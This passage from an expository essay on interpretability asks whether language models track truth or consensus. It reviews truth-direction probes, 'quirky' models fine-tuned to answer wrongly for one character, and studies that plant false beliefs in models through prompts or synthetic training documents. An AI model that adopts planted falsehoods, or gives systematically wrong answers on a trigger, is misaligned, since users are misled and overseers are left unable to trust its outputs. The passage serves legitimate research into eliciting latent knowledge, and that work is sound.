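A language model can search in a similar way. It proposes steps that resemble those in proofs it has read, and a program or the model itself checks whether each step follows from the ones before. If one attempt in 10,000 produces a valid proof, 30,000 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. Even a source imitator could discover a theorem this way, if it imitated mathematicians well enough to produce a valid proof occasionally and a checker rejected the rest. Stronger models need far fewer attempts and may understand a great deal of mathematics, but we can check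 their proofs by the same rules however they found them.

A proof checker is in effect an anchor for every question in its domain. Questions about the safety of a drug or the intentions of a medieval king have no comparable check, so a model has to rely on reports by people who may share a mistake. Skill at proofs could still help with testimony when facts constrain one another, as the capacities of joined tanks do, but it would not expose an error that leaves all the figures consistent.

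## Can tests of a model's internal beliefs settle the question?

The rival explanations differ in what a model represents, so researchers could try to test them by examining its activations. These are the long list of numbers into which a language model turns each token, and which it revises layer by layer before predicting the next token. If the model has learned to estimate whether a claim is true, that estimate should be somewhere in these numbers.

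### Probes and truth directions

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect simple statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model. They record the activations at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the following formula:

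P(statement is true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of the statement's activations in one layer (4,096 numbers in the Llama model they mainly studied), and μ is the average of these lists over all the training statements. The list w contains one weight for each activation. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding up the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

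We can picture w as an arrow in the space of possible activations. This arrow is the model's *truth direction* in that layer. The further a statement's activations lie along the arrow, the higher the probe's estimate that the statement is true. A simpler way to find a truth direction is to draw an arrow from the average activations of false statements to the average activations of true ones.

Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether such scores reflect what the model has learned by replacing a Llama model's weights with random numbers. The probes' scores on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

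A probe trained to detect truth may instead detect common belief. Labels on undisputed statements, such as "Paris is in France", cannot prevent this, because a researcher would assign the same labels whether the criterion was "true", "generally accepted" or "what an encyclopedia would say".

### Why training might produce a truth direction

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed that truth directions form because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In about 2,900 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so the figures may show only that denials cluster together.

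They then built a very small world in which the pattern holds by design. Every document has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. One example is "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a document are correct. Otherwise, the program picks both at random from the full set of |A| attributes.

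Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes and must predict the last token. If it can distinguish true documents from false ones, its loss is zero in a true document. In a false one, it can only spread its probability evenly, for a loss of ln |A|. Its average loss is therefore (1 − ρ) ln |A|.

A model that ignores the kind of document does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and dividing the rest among the others. Its loss is about −ln ρ in a true document and ln |A| − ln(1 − ρ) in a false one. If we average these and subtract the loss of the better-informed model, the terms with |A| cancel:

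saving = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability ρ. The result is exact in the limit of infinitely many attributes. The saving is greatest, at 0.69, when half the documents are true, and falls to 0.06 when 99 percent are. A model can achieve this saving by checking the first attribute against what it has memorised. For example, "France, Paris" indicates a true document and "France, Rome" a false one.

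In the main experiment, 99 percent of the training documents were true. Within 1,000 batches, the one-layer model had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even in false documents. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million documents, and at about the same time the model became less confident of the correct attribute in false documents. No truth direction appeared when every document was true.

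Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a simplified version of the network does this. The subject and the attribute each add to the activations, and if the two match, their contributions partly cancel and leave a smaller total. The network then rescales the total to a fixed length. Because the total is smaller after a match, the rescaling magnifies the prediction of the next attribute, and the model becomes more confident.

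Small models trained on ordinary sentences, such as ones about where people work, went through the same two phases. The researchers then tested Llama 3 8B, which was pretrained on ordinary text, with sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer in a sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the model's activations tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

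These results explain how a truth direction can arise from text alone. But "true" in the four-token world means the attribute that appears most often with a subject, and a consensus tracker would store that attribute too. The hidden bit describes the document rather than a fact, so it corresponds to the author's reliability. Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona account.

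The same reduction in loss would arise if the false documents agreed with each other. Suppose they always gave Rome as the capital of France and a fixed wrong attribute for each other subject. A model that could identify the kind of document would have no loss, and one that could not would have a loss equal to the binary entropy of ρ. The bit would distinguish two groups of writers, and if the groups were equally common, nothing in the documents would show which was truthful.

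A testimony model could contain a bit that represents its estimate of an author's reliability. It would also need a variable for each fact that could be updated by reports in many documents, with each report weighted by its author's reliability. The four-token experiments did not test whether documents that the language model recognised as unreliable had less influence on what it memorised.

### How far truth directions generalise

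A direction that represented truth should work for any kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the model's 32, the AUROC on the negated statements was close to zero, so the probes rated nearly every false statement above the true ones. We would expect this result from a probe that detected whether the city and country matched, much as the four-token network detects a match. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Truth directions for arithmetic appeared in even later layers, and telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions.

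More capable models seem to have more consistent truth directions. Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones across six topics. The probes failed on all six with Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six with the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B.

Surrounding text affects probes too, even if it is irrelevant to the claim. *Truth-value judgment in language models* compared the effect of a relevant premise with that of an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters. For many probes trained on statements without premises, the irrelevant text moved the reading about as much as the relevant premise did. Probes trained with premises made smaller errors of this kind. In a study of source trust, a heading might likewise change a probe's reading just by being there, so the study would need control headings that give no information about reliability.

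Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to sorting every statement into true or false. A two-way probe has to give one of those labels to "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", although both places are invented and no model could have learned anything about them. Their own probe adds a third category, "neither". Across 16 models, they found a third signal distinct from those for truth and falsehood, and the signals for truth and falsehood were not symmetrical. In some settings, common probes did worse than prompting the model directly.

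They also point out that researchers label statements by what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's own knowledge supports it strongly enough. This is a sensible thing to probe for, but finding it doesn't show whether the support comes from weighing testimony or from absorbing the general view. A consensus tracker could pass every test in this section so far, because a general view can be negated, can be about arithmetic, and may not exist for some statements.

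### Models that answer falsely for one character

In a more informative test, researchers make the model's output differ from the truth and look for the correct answer inside the model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so he would call "37 + 15 = 62" true and "37 + 15 = 52" false. The researchers did this with 12 sets of questions and eight models.

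They then trained probes on Alice's questions, where the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe could learn to read either. To see which one the probes had learned, they applied them to Bob's questions, where the two can differ. In the middle layers, the probes usually still indicated the correct answer. The best method closed 89 percent of the gap between a probe that followed Bob's errors and one that read Alice's knowledge.

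In a harder version, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method scored an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that followed Bob's errors would score 0.53 and one that read Alice's knowledge 0.87, so the best method closed 75 percent of the gap between them. In later layers, probes sometimes followed Bob's output instead.

This supports the finding by Joshi and colleagues that a model can compute the true answer even when it gives a false one, and it has the same limit. Alice was always right and only Bob made his particular errors, so the inner answer could be what Alice would say, or what most people would say. A test in which most of the training sources shared an error would separate these possibilities. Sums are a partial exception because a model can work out 37 + 15 without relying on anyone's opinion, but that also means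 they reveal little about how it handles testimony.

Researchers continue to use and extend this approach. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among its benchmarks for a newer method, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report the model's latent knowledge, instead of relying on an outside classifier. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations. As with the unnamed cities, the model represented something that no document stated. However, a shared opinion could explain reports in the same way that the secret word explains the hints.

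### The same claim under two framings

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, look for knowledge of the truth in a model's probabilities instead of its activations. They measure how probable the model finds a claim after an introduction that describes a factual statement, and again after one that describes a non-factual statement:

evidence = log P(claim | factual framing) − log P(claim | non-factual framing)

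Suppose a claim contains a rare name and has a probability of four in a trillion after the factual introduction and one in a trillion after the other. The rare name makes both numbers tiny, but its effect cancels when we take their ratio, which is 4. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.8 that the claim is factual. In practice, the researchers average over five pairs of introductions and adjust for the length of the claim.

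The test used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The AUROC was 0.78 in English and 0.69 on average. One version of asking the model directly whether the claim is true did about equally well on average. The contrast gave better calibrated probabilities, which differed from the actual frequencies by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.21 for the direct question.

This method is a poor test of whether a model reasons about testimony, because an introduction that announces a factual statement is a cue to the source. A model that had only learned to imitate what writers of factual documents say would also assign true claims a higher probability after such an introduction, so the contrast is another case of accuracy that depends on the source.

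The AUROC fell to 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai, even though each statement had a translation in every language. A claim is equally true in English and Thai, so the method's results depend on more than the truth of the claim. The models may understand Thai less well, or they may have learned what people write in each language without connecting it to a shared estimate of the facts.

### Whether a belief has consequences

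Someone who really believes that cakes bake best at 450 °F will set the oven to that temperature and expect a bakery to have higher energy bills. *Believe It or Not* used this idea to test false facts, including this one, that researchers had planted in a model. They planted some with persuasive prompts and others by training the model on synthetic documents that took the facts for granted. Both methods led the model to apply the false facts in related tasks. But when the researchers told it to scrutinise its beliefs, it often gave up the prompted facts and kept most of the trained ones.

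Ordinary truth probes did not reveal this difference, because they usually classified the false facts as true regardless of the method used to plant them. A probe can therefore indicate a belief that the model abandons under pressure. A stricter probe, trained to separate planted falsehoods from genuine facts, detected most of the falsehoods. According to the study, this need not indicate disbelief, because the probe may have relied on quirks of the synthetic documents, such as more words expressing surprise.

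Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make facts given in a prompt behave like facts learned in training. They fine-tuned a model on documents about many invented facts, each with a field before it that stated its fact. They then put a new false fact in the field, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They tested the model with questions that did not state this fact, such as how many metres above sea level Canada's capital sits, or what itinerary would suit its climate and altitude.

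An answer counted as belief only if it followed the false fact and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The new beliefs were weaker than those of models trained on documents about a single fact, which held up better when a user contradicted them. Sutradhar and Roger also examined which words the model's activations favoured as it answered. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" were more prominent when the field contained a false fact than a true one in the original model, but not in the fine-tuned model.

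The original model scored low partly because its answers almost always named the source of the false fact when they agreed with it. A model that reasons about testimony should do this. The fine-tuning trained the reverse of contextualization, since it taught the model to drop the attribution and treat whatever the field contained as known.

Testing whether a model draws out the consequences of a claim can distinguish a belief it uses from a sentence it merely repeats. Such tests are less useful for distinguishing what the model treats as true from what it imitates, since a model imitating a novelist can work out what follows from a false premise, just as a novelist can. Neither study planted a fact through named sources that disagreed about it. Doing so would show whether the model draws its conclusions from the version that the better sources support.

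Some philosophers doubt that a pretrained model's internal states could be beliefs at all. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a false belief is defective, whereas imagining something false, such as that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, is not. A pretrained model's states only have to help it predict text, so a false state that does this would not be defective. They add that rewarding truthful answers during fine-tuning could turn such states into beliefs. Whether or not the states count as beliefs, a testimony model needs, for each fact, a variable that affects its predictions of many sources in a particular way, and researchers can test for that directly.

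### Changing one fact and checking every source

The test would use a model trained on the invented newspapers that report whether the mineral tavrite dissolves in water. The researchers would find the activations that seem to represent the answer, change them, and see how the model's predictions for each newspaper move. In a testimony model, a source of reliability r should respond as follows:

change in P(source says "yes") = (2r − 1) × change in P(claim is true)

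The table shows what should happen if the change raises the model's estimate that tavrite dissolves from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Source | Reliability | P("yes") before | P("yes") after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Register* | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | +0.48 |
| *Courier* | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.62 | +0.24 |
| A newspaper that guesses | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| *Lantern* | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | −0.36 |

The *Lantern* is usually wrong, so its predicted report should move the other way. Researchers will not know in advance how far a given push moves the model's estimate, but the ratios between the changes in predicted reports do not depend on that. The prediction for the *Register* should always move twice as far as the prediction for the *Courier*. Predictions about unrelated minerals should stay the same.

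This pattern would rule out several other things that the researchers might have changed by mistake.

| What the researchers actually changed | *Register* | *Courier* | *Lantern* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimated truth about tavrite | +0.48 | +0.24 | −0.36 |
| The model's record of what the *Courier* said, from "no" to "yes" | +0.32 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| A general tendency to write "yes" | Up | Up | Up |
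| A signal that the current document is reliable | Towards the answer the model favours | Towards the answer the model favours | Towards the answer the model favours |

The second row comes from a model that has learned only how often each newspaper agrees with the *Courier*. Its changes for the *Register* and the *Lantern* are in the right ratio, so only the result for the *Courier* shows that this is all it has learned. The bit described in the last row is like the one in the four-token world. To avoid building the result into the test, researchers should locate the variable using only the *Register*'s articles and then test it on the other newspapers.

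If the predictions did not change, the researchers might have found a copy of the estimate that later layers ignore. They should first confirm that changing the variable alters the model's answer to a factual question about tavrite.

As with cross-checking, even a perfect result would not show whether the model represents truth or shared opinion. To distinguish them, the test must also have the model predict something that does not depend on the newspapers, such as the weight of solid left in a filter after someone stirs tavrite into water. If the model has separate variables for truth and opinion, changing the truth variable should change the predicted weight, while changing the opinion variable should change the predicted newspaper reports but not the weight.

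None of these studies has run this test. *Truth-value judgment in language models* comes closest to changing a single fact. The researchers moved the activations for premises, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", along a truth direction towards "false". The probe's reading for conclusions that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues changed a truth direction and measured the effect on the model's next word. Neither experiment compared the predicted reports of different sources.

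Quirky models would be a convenient place to start. Mallen and colleagues avoided making Bob say the opposite of the truth, so changing the model's estimate would not necessarily move his answers in any particular direction. Researchers could add a third character who always gives the wrong answer and a fourth who is right 70 percent of the time.
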